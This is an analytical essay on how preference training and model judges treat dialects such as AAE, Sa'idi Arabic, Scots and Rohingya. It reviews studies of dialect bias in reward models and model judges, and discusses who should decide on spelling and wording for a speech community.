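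Most of the labels also came from models rather than people. GPT-4 rated the replies in UltraFeedback, the public collection behind Zephyr and Tülu 2, and the developers of Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 mainly used GPT-4o. Together these models account for eight of the ten lineages. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested had more mixed training. At least six used UltraFeedback, and some of those also used collections that people had labelled. In RewardBench's answer key, some labels come from people and others rest on the assumption that a stronger model's reply is better than a weaker one's.

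Human raters therefore cannot have directly caused most of what Kou and colleagues measured. They could have caused it indirectly, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on human preferences, but the AI judges may just as well have learned the bias from their training text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated text in AAE as less professional in tone than text in standard English, and rated its writer as less educated.

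Some of the pattern appears before any preference labels are used. The base OLMo-2-7B model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatized ones, and later training lowered the matching but did not create that order. Kou and colleagues compare training stages in two OLMo-2 lineages. In both, before any adjustment, training to imitate example replies favoured British and Australian spelling over AAE and Singlish by more than DPO did, although no rater chooses between two replies at that stage. Yang also found that nine base models predicted problems written in AAE less well than the standard versions, giving each token a little over half the probability on average.

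Preference training could add to the bias despite having so few dialect examples if judges reward polished, formal replies and the model generalizes from them. The model would then move away from AAE even if no AAE reply had lost a comparison in its training data. This explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it directly.

Kou and colleagues tested whether labels can change how a model treats dialect. They retrained the smallest OLMo-2 model with DPO on 120,000 of its original preference pairs, plus new pairs in which the chosen reply was in AAE or Singlish and the rejected one was the same reply in the standard variety. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 new pairs made no detectable difference to how closely the model matched the user's dialect on features held out of training. Adding 60,000, a third of the total, raised matching in all four runs, by an average of 0.043 on a scale where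 1 means matching the user fully.

Preference labels can therefore make a model use more dialect, but the experiment needed far more of them than dialect prompts would naturally supply. Adding pairs in which the standard reply won changed nothing, probably because the model already used almost no dialect. The experiment could not show whether such labels had helped cause that low use.

What raters are asked to judge also has a large effect on the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on labels for helpfulness and another on labels for harmlessness, then tested both on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 52% of cases, and the harmlessness model did so in 4%. The two sets of labels came from different conversations, so the instructions were not the only difference.

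### Did Nigerian raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

ChatGPT uses "delve" far more than scientists did before ChatGPT existed. The best-known claim about raters' influence on a model's language attributes this to the English of the people who rated its replies, such as Nigerians, in which the word is said to be more common. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) traces this hypothesis to a press article by Hern. If it is correct, a variety that software usually neglects would have shaped how millions of people's texts now sound.

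Juzek and Ward looked for 21 words of this kind, including "delve", in collections of English from different countries. They found no variety in which the words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the collections contain about a million words, so a rare word may appear just a few times. They also asked people to compare scientific abstracts with and without the words. That experiment was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve" at the start of an abstract.

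Juzek and Ward ran a better experiment the following year, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They first compared a base Llama model with its preference-trained version to see which words the second used more. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts on the same topics and of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few. They left out "delve" and other words that people already associate with AI.

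They recruited 400 people from countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters there. About half the possible ratings remained after they removed participants who were inattentive or very fast. The raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

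Raters might not notice a preference this small in themselves, and a developer who checked a few hundred labels would probably miss it, but training can amplify it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, and training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the wordier version by 2.6. But "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, so by this arithmetic the developers must have optimized much harder, or something else contributed.

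The experiment supports the idea that raters' taste in words affects a model's vocabulary. Juzek and Ward recruited no comparison group from Britain or the United States, however, so the experiment doesn't show that Nigerians' taste is different. It also could not test "delve" itself.

### An experiment that would isolate the raters

To measure the raters' contribution, a researcher would have to change the raters and nothing else. Two groups, such as AAE speakers and non-speakers, would compare the same replies to the same prompts under the same instructions. The researcher would train one reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same base model, and then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. Repeating this several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

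Work by Mire and colleagues, by Yang, Kou and colleagues, and by Juzek and Ward shows that many reward models judge AAE text less accurately, that DPO is associated with different treatment of different varieties, and that large numbers of artificial labels can change how much dialect a model uses. None of these studies shows that the prejudices of human raters produced the bias in any of these models, so that remains an inference. It is reasonable for a reward model trained mainly on people's choices between dialect and standard replies, but weak for the open lineages, whose labels came mostly from AI and whose data contained hardly any dialect.

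### Remedies and their measured effects

Developers who suspect that their raters want different things can first check the data for signs of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to give each reply a range of scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the labels. When they mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the share of variation explained by the replies fell to 0.53, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets.

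Scoring each reply by the bottom of its range also made training more cautious. In one version of the method, this cut the harmful reply's win rate from 32% to 13% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The study did not test this scoring on dialect, where it might penalize a reply for dividing raters, because a reply that some love and others dislike has a low bottom score. It would be safer to treat a wide range as a reason to ask speakers of the dialect.

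Another remedy is to build a preference for dialect into the training data. Painter and colleagues took the preferred replies from UltraFeedback, used rules to convert them into Australian, Indian or Northern British English, and labelled the dialect version as the better reply. This produced between 11,800 and 18,400 pairs per variety. They also tested rewarding dialect features directly, with 80% of the weight on the features and 20% on preserving the meaning. In all three model families, the method that optimized this reward most strongly produced the fewest recognizable dialect markers.

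Pairs in which dialect always wins create a different problem. In Kou and colleagues' experiment with 60,000 added pairs, the model also began using dialect with people who had written in standard English. To prevent this, the team designed calibrated accommodation pairs. They start with the model's own standard reply and make two dialect versions, one with about as many dialect features as the user's request and one with features in every sentence. The pairs teach the model three preferences:

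- For a dialect user, the matched version beats the standard one.
- For a dialect user, the matched version beats the overloaded one.
- For a standard-English user, the standard version beats the overloaded one.

The table compares the results with those from one-sided pairs, which were made with the same software but in which the dialect reply is always preferred. In both cases, the pairs made up a third of the training data for the smallest OLMo-2 model. Except in the Singlish row, the figures are differences from a control model trained only on standard replies.

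| Measure | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching of dialect features not used in training (1 = full) | +0.201 | +0.173 |
| Dialect features per 100 words in replies to standard-English users | +0.378 | +0.001 |
| Dialect features per 100 words after a request for standard English | +2.42 | +0.68 |
| Singlish features, compared with the user's own rate | 10.4 times | 0.79 times |

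Training on the calibrated pairs produced nearly the same gain without making the model answer standard-English users in dialect, and the model followed instructions as well as before. Training the model only to imitate the matched replies produced no gain, so the improvement apparently depended on contrasting them with rejected replies.

The method still failed three of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues set in advance. Replies to AAE users contained only 17% as many of the trained dialect features as the users' own requests, and the model kept using some dialect after a user had explicitly asked for standard English. The method also barely worked on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where it raised matching by only 0.017, compared with 0.154 for one-sided pairs.

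The dialect in these pairs came from rules, as it did in the work of Painter and Mire and their colleagues. Kou and colleagues recruited no outside participants, so their figures measure how many dialect features the model used, but not whether AAE or Singlish speakers would find the replies natural or want them.

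## Whether language models can judge in place of speakers

Developers already use models for much of the judging. A model can score thousands of replies in an afternoon and needs no recruiting, which is most appealing when speakers are hard to recruit, as with Kokborok or Sa'idi Arabic. But models learn a variety from text, and such varieties usually have little of it, so the model is judging writing in a variety it has had little training on.

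Other steps in development make this worse. Before training, developers filter out text that software classes as low quality, and *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites research in which such filters disproportionately removed non-standard writing. In a small language, the only model good enough to judge may also be the one that wrote the replies, and models tend to overrate their own text.

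*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges outside English-only work. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with an answer key in at least one language, but that language was sometimes English. One team built a judge for dialogue in five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of them used model judges on text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

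A model that writes a dialect badly may still be able to judge it, just as people often recognise good prose that they could not write. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, speakers rated GPT-4o mini's Bavarian 1.1 out of 3 for how dialectal it was, and a hand-translated sentence 2.5. A separate test is needed to find out whether a model can tell such sentences apart.

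### Cairene and Sa'idi Arabic

Eida and colleagues ran a test of this kind on five models. They took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi Arabic and changed a feature, usually only one, to its equivalent in Cairene, the prestigious dialect of educated people in Cairo. They also made a version with an invented form of similar length. For example, Cairene marks the future with "h", and Sa'idi has its own marker. The invented version used "d", which no Arabic dialect uses to mark the future. This produced 134 minimal pairs, sentences that differ as little as possible.

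A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. For each of the three versions, the team added up the logarithms of these probabilities and divided the sum by the sentence's length, so that long sentences would not score worse. They then ranked the versions by this score.

| Version ranked most probable | Four models with Arabic training | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
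| Cairene | About 80% | 50% |
| Sa'idi | About 18% | About 39% |
| Invented form | About 2% | 11% |

Where Cairene ranked first, Sa'idi still ranked above the invented form in about 90% of cases, so the models had learned enough to distinguish Sa'idi from nonsense. But a developer who used these probabilities to choose between replies would mostly get Cairene, even in a sentence that was otherwise Sa'idi.

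More training on "Egyptian Arabic" did not stop NileChat from favouring Cairene over Sa'idi. It was the only model that ranked Egyptian sentences above Modern Standard Arabic, but it favoured Cairene about as strongly as the other Arabic-trained models did.

However, the models did not rank all southern Egyptian text last. When the team compared whole sentences from three cities, the models generally ranked those from Aswan, in the far south, above those from Cairo. These sentences differed in many ways at once, so this comparison is a poorer test of any one feature.

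The preference for Cairene had only a small effect on models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With one feature changed, the accuracy of three models in Sa'idi ranged from 1.7 percentage points below their accuracy in Cairene to 0.1 points above it. With two or more features changed, it was 0.8 to 3.9 points below. A model can therefore answer questions in Sa'idi nearly as well as in Cairene and still be a poor judge of Sa'idi wording.

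All five models are small by current standards. The list of dialect features came from decades-old surveys, although the team checked it against recent recordings.

### What a sentence's probability measures

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, break a sentence's probability into parts:

P(sentence) = sum of P(message) × P(g | message) × P(sentence | message, g)

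Here g indicates whether the writer expressed the message grammatically or made an error, and the sum is over every message the sentence might express. An ungrammatical sentence with a likely message can therefore have a higher probability than a grammatical one with an unlikely message. GPT-2, an early model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

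Minimal pairs reduce this problem by keeping the message nearly constant. Hu and colleagues tested 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that differences in probability within pairs correlated with differences in people's acceptability judgments.

Their argument assumes that each message has only one grammatical form, so a choice between two correct wordings counts as part of the message. Cairene and Sa'idi sentences are both grammatical, so the difference in the probabilities a language model assigns them depends largely on how often each variety appears in its training text.

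Suppose a model has learned both Cairene and Sa'idi Arabic perfectly, but 95% of its Egyptian training text was Cairene and only 5% was Sa'idi. Before the sentence begins, the odds of a Cairene future marker over a Sa'idi one are 19 to 1. If the words before the marker are ten times as likely in Sa'idi as in Cairene, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1. The Cairene marker is still more likely, even though the model has made no mistake about either grammar.

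A form can be rare in writing and still sound natural to its speakers, as "div" does in the North East of Scotland, so a form's probability is not an acceptability judgment. The Egyptian study's comparison between Sa'idi and invented forms is closer to such a judgment, but it was an easy test. A useful judge would also have to reject fakes made of real words, which the study did not include. One such fake, "I were crying", fooled Maher's mainstream English speakers.

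Developers can instead ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues warn that this underestimates what models have learned, because a correct answer also requires knowing what "grammatical" means. A model may have learned that word from people who use it to mean "standard".

### Prejudice in models' verdicts

Models can also reproduce what people believe about a variety's speakers. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) by adapting the matched-guise method from the Montreal experiment. They gave models tweets with the same meaning in AAE and standard English, then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with various adjectives. For AAE, most of the models favoured adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the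 1930s. When the prompt named the writer's race instead, the adjectives were much more positive. Training on human feedback widened this gap, so a developer who tested only for open racism would have missed the problem.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, extended this work to seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. They showed ten models pairs of Wikipedia passages, one in dialect and one in standard German, and asked which writer each adjective in a list matched. All ten models showed significant bias against the dialect writers. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but the models linked them to unfriendly adjectives. When asked to match the two writers to jobs, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education.

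Bui and colleagues found that telling models a writer used a dialect increased bias even more than showing them the dialect. This seems to conflict with Hofmann's result, but his team named a race rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid insulting races without doing the same for dialects. If so, telling a model judge that a reply is in Bavarian could make its verdict less fair.

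Presenting two varieties side by side can also affect how models judge them. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English tweets worse than their standard equivalents, and the gap generally grew when the prompt included both tweets. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger with both tweets in the prompt. Some other Llama models did not show this increase consistently.

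Preference labels usually come from side-by-side comparisons, so this is a reason to have model judges score each reply separately. Kondapally and colleagues also trained a Llama model to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. In side-by-side ratings, the training narrowed the gap between the two tweets' scores for four of the 12 traits and widened it for the other eight.

In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba asked GPT-4 to rate the professionalism of news texts from 1 to 10. GPT-4 gave lower scores to versions in Nigerian English and described some local features as errors. Educated Nigerians and the national news media use this variety, so GPT-4 penalized language that counts as professional in Nigeria. The study used only four texts, each in two versions, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

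In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tried to separate prejudice about race from prejudice about prestige. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in standard American English, African American English (AAE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken but stigmatized variety, and measured the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives describing the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable for AAE and 13% more probable for Pidgin, but 15% less probable for Nigerian Standard English.

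Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) quotes Orji as saying that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". That claim is too strong because the AAE sentences were real tweets, while a language model wrote both Nigerian versions, which two Nigerian speakers then checked. Of the four sets, the Nigerian Standard English sentences were the easiest for the ten models to predict, which may reflect their polished, model-like prose rather than the prestige of the dialect.

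The dialect effects were also small, only modestly larger than those Abdullah and Orji found when they repeated the test with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Some results do not look like a stereotype. For a Pidgin-speaking roommate, "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable, by almost the same amount. Others are harder to dismiss, such as "foreign" becoming 135% more probable for a Pidgin-speaking neighbour.

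Most of these experiments measured opinions about writers, while a judge of AI text rates replies. Opinions about the writer and ratings of the reply are likely to overlap when the instructions ask for a "professional" or "articulate" reply.

### Dialect written into rules

A program can also judge dialect by following a list of rules. Multi-VALUE, which Caleb Ziems and colleagues released in 2023, converts standard English into other dialects using features catalogued in eWAVE. Programs of this kind usually turn the catalogue's ratings into probabilities. They apply a feature rated as pervasive whenever the sentence allows it, a moderately common one 60% of the time and a very rare one 30% of the time. A feature detector instead searches a text for the listed features and counts them.

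A converter built on such a list has to encode one view of a dialect. When Oh and colleagues had linguists rate the eWAVE features again, their ratings of what people use matched the catalogue for only 34% of features. The mismatches don't necessarily mean the catalogue is wrong, because its ratings come from published descriptions, some of regional speech, while Oh's linguists rated current use across whole countries. But someone using the converter's output will not see this disagreement.

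Rules can also be too general. The eWAVE entry for a plural "you" covers "y'all", "youse" and "you guys", and systems built on it put "y'all" where speakers would say "youse". A rule that drops "is" at a fixed rate would not reproduce the pattern in Bender's data on AAE.

Testing one program with another can hide these faults. *DIA-HARM* (2026) used Multi-VALUE to produce 195,000 examples in 50 English dialects and tested 16 systems for detecting disinformation. Converting human-written texts reduced detection scores by 1.4 to 3.6 points. This shows that the rules' changes make the systems perform worse, but not how the systems would handle what people in those 50 communities write. If a detector built from the same list then accepts the converter's output, that shows only that the two programs are consistent with each other.

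A detector used as a judge also gives a reply a higher score for packing in features, which the annotators in the study by Painter and colleagues did not do. Still, anyone can read a detector's rules, which is an advantage over both models and people. A speaker who finds "thou" in the Irish rules can have it removed, but nobody can remove a single prejudice from a model that precisely.

### Where models agree with speakers

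The best results for model judges come from varieties of large languages. *TELEVAL* (2025) tests, among other things, how Chinese voice assistants respond to speakers of five dialects. GPT-4o's and a Qwen3 model's scores for 500 replies each had a correlation of more than 0.73 with human annotators' scores. The annotators worked from their own guidelines, and the team did not choose them for agreeing with the models. They agreed with one another more about dialect than about empathy, so dialect is not always the hardest quality to judge.

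Painter and colleagues asked people and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, which of two training methods produced more dialectal text. The people and the model broadly agreed for Indian and British English. For translations into Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic, *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that a model's average scores were mostly within a point of people's. This is encouraging, but a judge that gave every translation the same middling score could also come close to people's average. The gap was larger for the model that translated worst, where a developer most needs a reliable warning.

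How closely language models agree with native speakers depends on what they are judging. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers on 100 tutoring replies across ten African languages. Their ratings were closest on whether a reply was coherent and natural, and further apart on its teaching value and linguistic accuracy, which GPT-5.2 scored lower than the speakers did. Earlier research on GPT-4 found that it made the opposite error and scored too generously, especially in languages with few resources. Developers therefore cannot correct model judges by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

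Results for Bashkir show that a ranking can be badly wrong. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, three native speakers and three open judge models scored text from six systems on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Proper use of Bashkir | Native speakers | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 3.82 | 2.56 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.33 | 2.66 |

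A developer relying on the model judges would have picked GPT-2, a far weaker system. The speakers agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77), so disagreement among them does not explain the difference.

Models also score low in small languages when they judge correctness rather than style. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked seven models to pick the correct one of two answers in 15 languages. The models did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some scored close to chance. When one answer was in English and the other was not, most models favoured the English one, whether or not it was right. Unfamiliar wording explained only part of this preference.

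Some researchers test whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. According to the survey of 33 papers, one such study found an average kappa of only about 0.3 across 25 languages. Even a high kappa would not show that a judge is right, because it can be consistently wrong (*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025).

Many of these judges are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. But good results in one language are weak evidence of how well a model will judge another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers must validate both the model and the prompt for each language before using them.

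### What a model may judge

The evidence supports different uses for the different questions contained in "Which reply is better?"

| Question | What a model may do | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply helpful and correct? | Score most replies, if it understands the variety | Speakers score a sample, and the developer tests whether changing only the dialect changes the model's score |
| Is the wording possible? | Flag likely nonsense for review | Local speakers review flagged wording and some that passed |
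| Would speakers naturally say it? | Sort replies for review once it has matched local speakers | Local speakers decide disputed forms and keep testing the judge |
| Does it suit an assistant? | Predict what surveyed users would choose | Intended users give their own preferences |

The human-judged sample must contain enough dialect. Suppose only 10% of the test replies include local forms. A model judge that is wrong about all of these and right about the rest would still score 90%. Developers should therefore include real dialect, standard text and plausible fake dialect in the sample, and report accuracy on local forms separately.

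Estimates of a judge's accuracy are also less precise when the sample is small. If a judge matches speakers on 85% of 200 replies containing local forms, a rough 95% interval for its true accuracy is 80% to 90%. With 50 replies, the interval is 75% to 95%, so the judge could be useful or could be wrong a quarter of the time.

The survey also recommends that developers describe the people they compare the model with, including their language competence. A model that agrees closely with three graduates in Cairo has been tested only against Cairene judgment, so a developer would still need people from Upper Egypt to find out whether it can judge Sa'idi.

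## Who may decide for a speech community

In 2018, a Translators without Borders glossary for aid workers in Bangladesh's Rohingya refugee camps translated "complaint" as "muadima". A woman named Hla told NPR that the word referred only to court cases. AK Rahim, the nonprofit's staff sociolinguist, agreed and said that in hindsight he would choose the more colloquial "bisaar dohn". Refugees and aid workers in a focus group had listed the terms they needed, and members of the community then helped with the work (Michigan Public, 2018), but only the nonprofit could change the glossary.

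Developers of language technology often exercise this kind of authority without noticing. Translators without Borders is now part of CLEAR Global, which works on language barriers in emergencies. In 2026, four of its staff, Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues, in *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*, used Rohingya to illustrate five questions that they consider open:

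- Where is a community's limited time best spent?
- Who decides which variety a system serves?
- Where does a spelling standard come from when none exists?
- What counts as a correct transcription when spellings legitimately differ?
- Who decides which errors matter most?

They were writing about voice technology, but anyone who collects ratings of written replies has to answer the same questions, if only by default. Recordings of Rohingya would show how people speak, but not whose Rohingya a system should use.

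### Which Rohingya, and whose opinion

Between 1.8 and 2.8 million people speak Rohingya. When the refugee response began in 2017, many aid agencies relied on staff who spoke Chittagonian, a closely related local language. According to *Knowledge to action* (2023), CLEAR Global's review of research on the response, many of those staff overestimated how well refugees understood them. In a survey it cites, 72% of respondents said their organisation used Rohingya-speaking volunteers, but 74% said it still used Chittagonian speakers for everyday communication.

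Serving Rohingya instead of Chittagonian doesn't suit everyone, though it seems the obvious correction. More than 30,000 registered refugees live in two older camps, many since the early 1990s or since birth. They generally identify as Rohingya, but their speech has changed after decades in Bangladesh, and Translators without Borders' *Language characteristics and perspectives of long-term Rohingya refugees* (2021) recommends communicating with them in both Rohingya and Chittagonian. Recent arrivals might well mark such mixed speech as an error. Translators without Borders' *Bridging community and humanitarian approaches to SRH in Rohingya communities* (2022) found camp residents who wanted health workers to speak Rohingya without Chittagonian, Bangla or English words. A developer who trained a model on that preference would be following one group's wishes and disadvantaging another group.

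Consulting a whole community is difficult because the method determines who answers. Rohingya men prefer loudspeaker announcements and community meetings, while women often depend on visits to their homes. One 35-year-old woman explained, "we do not go anywhere outside our house". A public meeting about which variety to use would mostly record men's opinions, and a rating app would miss people who have no phone or cannot read.

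The people a developer does reach may be too polite to criticize its output. CLEAR Global reports that many Rohingya consider complaining culturally unacceptable, and cites research in which the interviewer's language and ethnicity affected how honest people were willing to be. Rating a reply one out of five is a kind of complaint, so high scores could reflect politeness as much as the quality of the Rohingya. In some cases, people have spoken more freely to a neutral outsider of their own gender in a private place. An outsider may therefore sometimes be the better person to collect judgments, even when only community members can make them.

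Users also have the best claim to decide which errors matter. Rohingya has no direct equivalents for "repatriation" and "safety", two words that refugees need to understand to decide whether to return to Myanmar. A linguist counting errors would give a bad translation of "repatriation" the same weight as a misspelt greeting.

### When several spellings are correct

In an early survey, two-thirds of refugees preferred written information in Rohingya, but the language has no universally accepted script, according to Translators without Borders' *The language lesson*. People have written it in Arabic, Latin and Burmese letters, and in Hanifi Rohingya, an alphabet that a Rohingya scholar devised in the 1980s. Outsiders who need to write in Rohingya choose a script themselves. For example, NYU Global TIES for Children's *iRRRd Glossary*, made for a study of mothers and babies, uses Latin and Bangla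 letters.

Governments also have a say. The charity Children on the Edge offers an app that teaches people to read and write Rohingya, and describes the app's launch as a sign that Bangladesh has formally approved the language for refugees in one of the camps. So a state where the refugees cannot vote can influence whether they learn to write their own language.

Without an agreed spelling, a sentence can have several correct transcriptions, and the usual measures stop working. Word error rate, the standard score for speech recognition, is the number of words a system changes, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If four words in a ten-word sentence each have two accepted spellings, the sentence has 16 correct transcriptions. Two careful speakers who chose spellings at random would differ on two words on average. If a researcher used one speaker's version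 as the reference, the other's would have an error rate of 20% on average, even though it contained no mistakes.

Replacing the formula with human raters doesn't solve this. If two replies differ only in spelling, a rater who has to pick one will probably pick the spelling she uses herself. Suppose 60% of raters share her habit. Reward-model training would then give that spelling an advantage of 0.41, and with β at 0.1, a model that started with an even split would end up using it about 98% of the time. The model would have a spelling standard that nobody had chosen, and people who read enough of its text might come to think the other spelling is wrong.

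Some projects avoid choosing between competing versions, as the Southern Thai team did with its spellings and Küpers does with his paired translations. For Marma, a language of Bangladesh, CLEAR Global's *Marma TTS and text data resources* gives each sentence in original and normalised forms, so later users can see what normalisation changed.

These methods are good for scoring text but not for deciding what a model should write, because a scorer can accept 16 spellings of a sentence and a model has to produce one. In a private conversation, the model could copy the user's own spelling. On a clinic's notice board there is no single user to copy, so somebody has to choose which spelling to use.

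Developers can avoid the choice by serving only varieties that already have a standard, but this excludes speakers of the others. In Namibia's 2011 census, 49% of households spoke some form of Oshiwambo at home, but only 21.2% spoke Oshikwanyama and 15.1% Oshindonga, the two dialects that Küpers covers. On those figures, about a quarter of Oshiwambo-speaking households use a dialect that the benchmark leaves out. Starting with the two written dialects is sensible, but it adds to the advantage that earlier decisions about schooling gave them.

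### Scots Wikipedia

Sometimes nobody competent is in charge. For years, an American teenager who could not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots edition of Wikipedia. Verdict, a technology news site, reported more than 100,000 edits between 2013 and 2020. The teenager seems to have acted in good faith, but translated English word by word, sometimes incorrectly, and kept the English grammar. The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) puts the output at about 20,000 articles. It says the writer started around 2008, at age 12, but was 19 in 2020. Those ages fit Verdict's dates better.

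Some Scots speakers had been saying for years that something was wrong with Scots Wikipedia, but other readers drew different conclusions. According to WordDisk's *Scots Wikipedia*, a journalist wrote in 2014 that the site read like a transcription of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent, and a Wikipedia editor had proposed closing it because they thought it was a joke. People who think Scots is only badly spelt English have no reason to be suspicious of articles written that way. Chris Robinson, the director of the Dictionary of the Scots Language, had welcomed the site's success as an answer to those who "decry Scots". Robinson was commenting only on the existence of a thriving Scots site, but a casual reader could easily have taken this as an endorsement of its articles.

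In August 2020, a Reddit user called Ultach finally persuaded people that the Scots Wikipedia articles were bad. Ultach held no office, but the criticism was convincing because anyone who knew Scots could check it. The sample article had almost no Scots vocabulary, misused what it had, and followed English grammar throughout. The teenager who had written the articles accepted this. People then asked the Scots Language Centre for advice. Its director, Michael Dempster, offered to mediate and helped set up a group to rewrite the articles. More than 100 people volunteered, many of them Scots speakers. The centre had no power over Wikipedia, so its standing depended on its reputation and on the volunteers' willingness to work with it.

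Ultach did not need to decide which Scots was best, because the articles were wrong in every kind of Scots. The volunteers had to choose among varieties, since the Doric of Aberdeenshire, the Scots of Ayrshire and the Scots of Glasgow all differ. "Everyone's got their own standard," the Scots activist Pennie says in National Geographic's *Can TikTok resurrect Scots?* Other speakers hope that official recognition will bring more consistency, partly to prevent another such affair. But preventing a repeat requires someone to read the articles, and a speaker from any of these places could have spotted the fake ones without a national standard.

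### Greenlandic Wikipedia

The Greenlandic edition had a similar problem and far fewer people to fix it. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. People who did not know the language had filled the site with machine translations. Eurac Research's *Greenland* recounts that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were often unreadable or wrong.

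In 2025, Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives two reasons: the site had never developed a viable community, and machine-made text had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Anyone can check the first by looking at the list of contributors. Checking the second requires reading Greenlandic, and that judgment came mainly from an outsider, Wehr, a German who had learned the language. The committee's members are international volunteers who answer to the Wikimedia movement, not to Greenland. Their decision was probably right, but they had standing to decide only what Wikimedia should host, not how Greenlanders should write.

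Bad Wikipedia pages do more damage in a small language because people and software have little else to learn from. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their Wikipedia editions were uncorrected machine translations. In Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic spoken in Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. A model trained on such pages learns the errors, and a rater who looks up a doubtful word may find the same error there and take it as confirmation.

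### Academies, elders and other candidates

People usually say that a language academy should decide on spelling. It can publish one set of rules that schools, newspapers and software all follow. The Basque academy began doing this in 1968, and its common standard made it much easier to publish and teach in a language whose dialects differ widely.

An academy can also promote its own members' speech, so prestige bias can exist within a small language as well as between that language and a national one. The Quechua academy in Cusco, the old Inca capital in Peru, has long presented the city's Quechua as the purest. It insists on writing five vowels, although Peru's education ministry adopted an alphabet with three in 1985 and most linguists think three are enough. Its members have tended to be educated townspeople who also speak Spanish. A developer who adopted the academy's rules would have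 a community body's approval, but the resulting model might still treat the speech of a farmer from another region as bad Quechua.

Elders may be the only people who remember a word or use an idiom without effort, and in some shrinking languages they are the only fluent speakers left. But their standards can also be strict enough to harm the language. Nancy Dorian discussed several cases in *Purism vs. Compromise in Language Revitalization and Language Revival* (1994), including Nahuatl in Mexico, where older speakers' severe purism could discourage younger ones from speaking the language at all. A chatbot that corrected every Spanish loanword in a teenager's Nahuatl would probably have the same effect.

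Revived languages also bring a conflict between traditional speakers, who learned the language at home, and new speakers, who learned it at school or as adults. Dorian describes how Irish revivalists cared about historical forms while the remaining native speakers cared about local idiom. New speakers often use constructions from their first language that traditional speakers find foreign, but they may also write most of the messages a chatbot receives. If traditional speakers alone decide, the model may correct the way most of its users write. If the majority decides, the model may lose the features traditional speakers value most. Neither group should be asked to speak for both, but traditional speakers can judge what belongs to their own speech, and new speakers can say what they want to read.

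Rival groups can sometimes agree on a written standard, as Cornish revivalists did. Cornish died out as a community language around 1800, and its revivalists later split into camps with different spellings. In 2008 they accepted a shared written form that allows alternative spellings for some sounds. No camp won outright, and the agreement covered only schools and public use, where a shared form was needed.

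Teachers correct texts every day and know what learners can read. But many have spent their careers replacing local forms with standard ones, which makes them risky judges of a stigmatized variety. If no school teaches the variety, there are also no teachers of it to consult.

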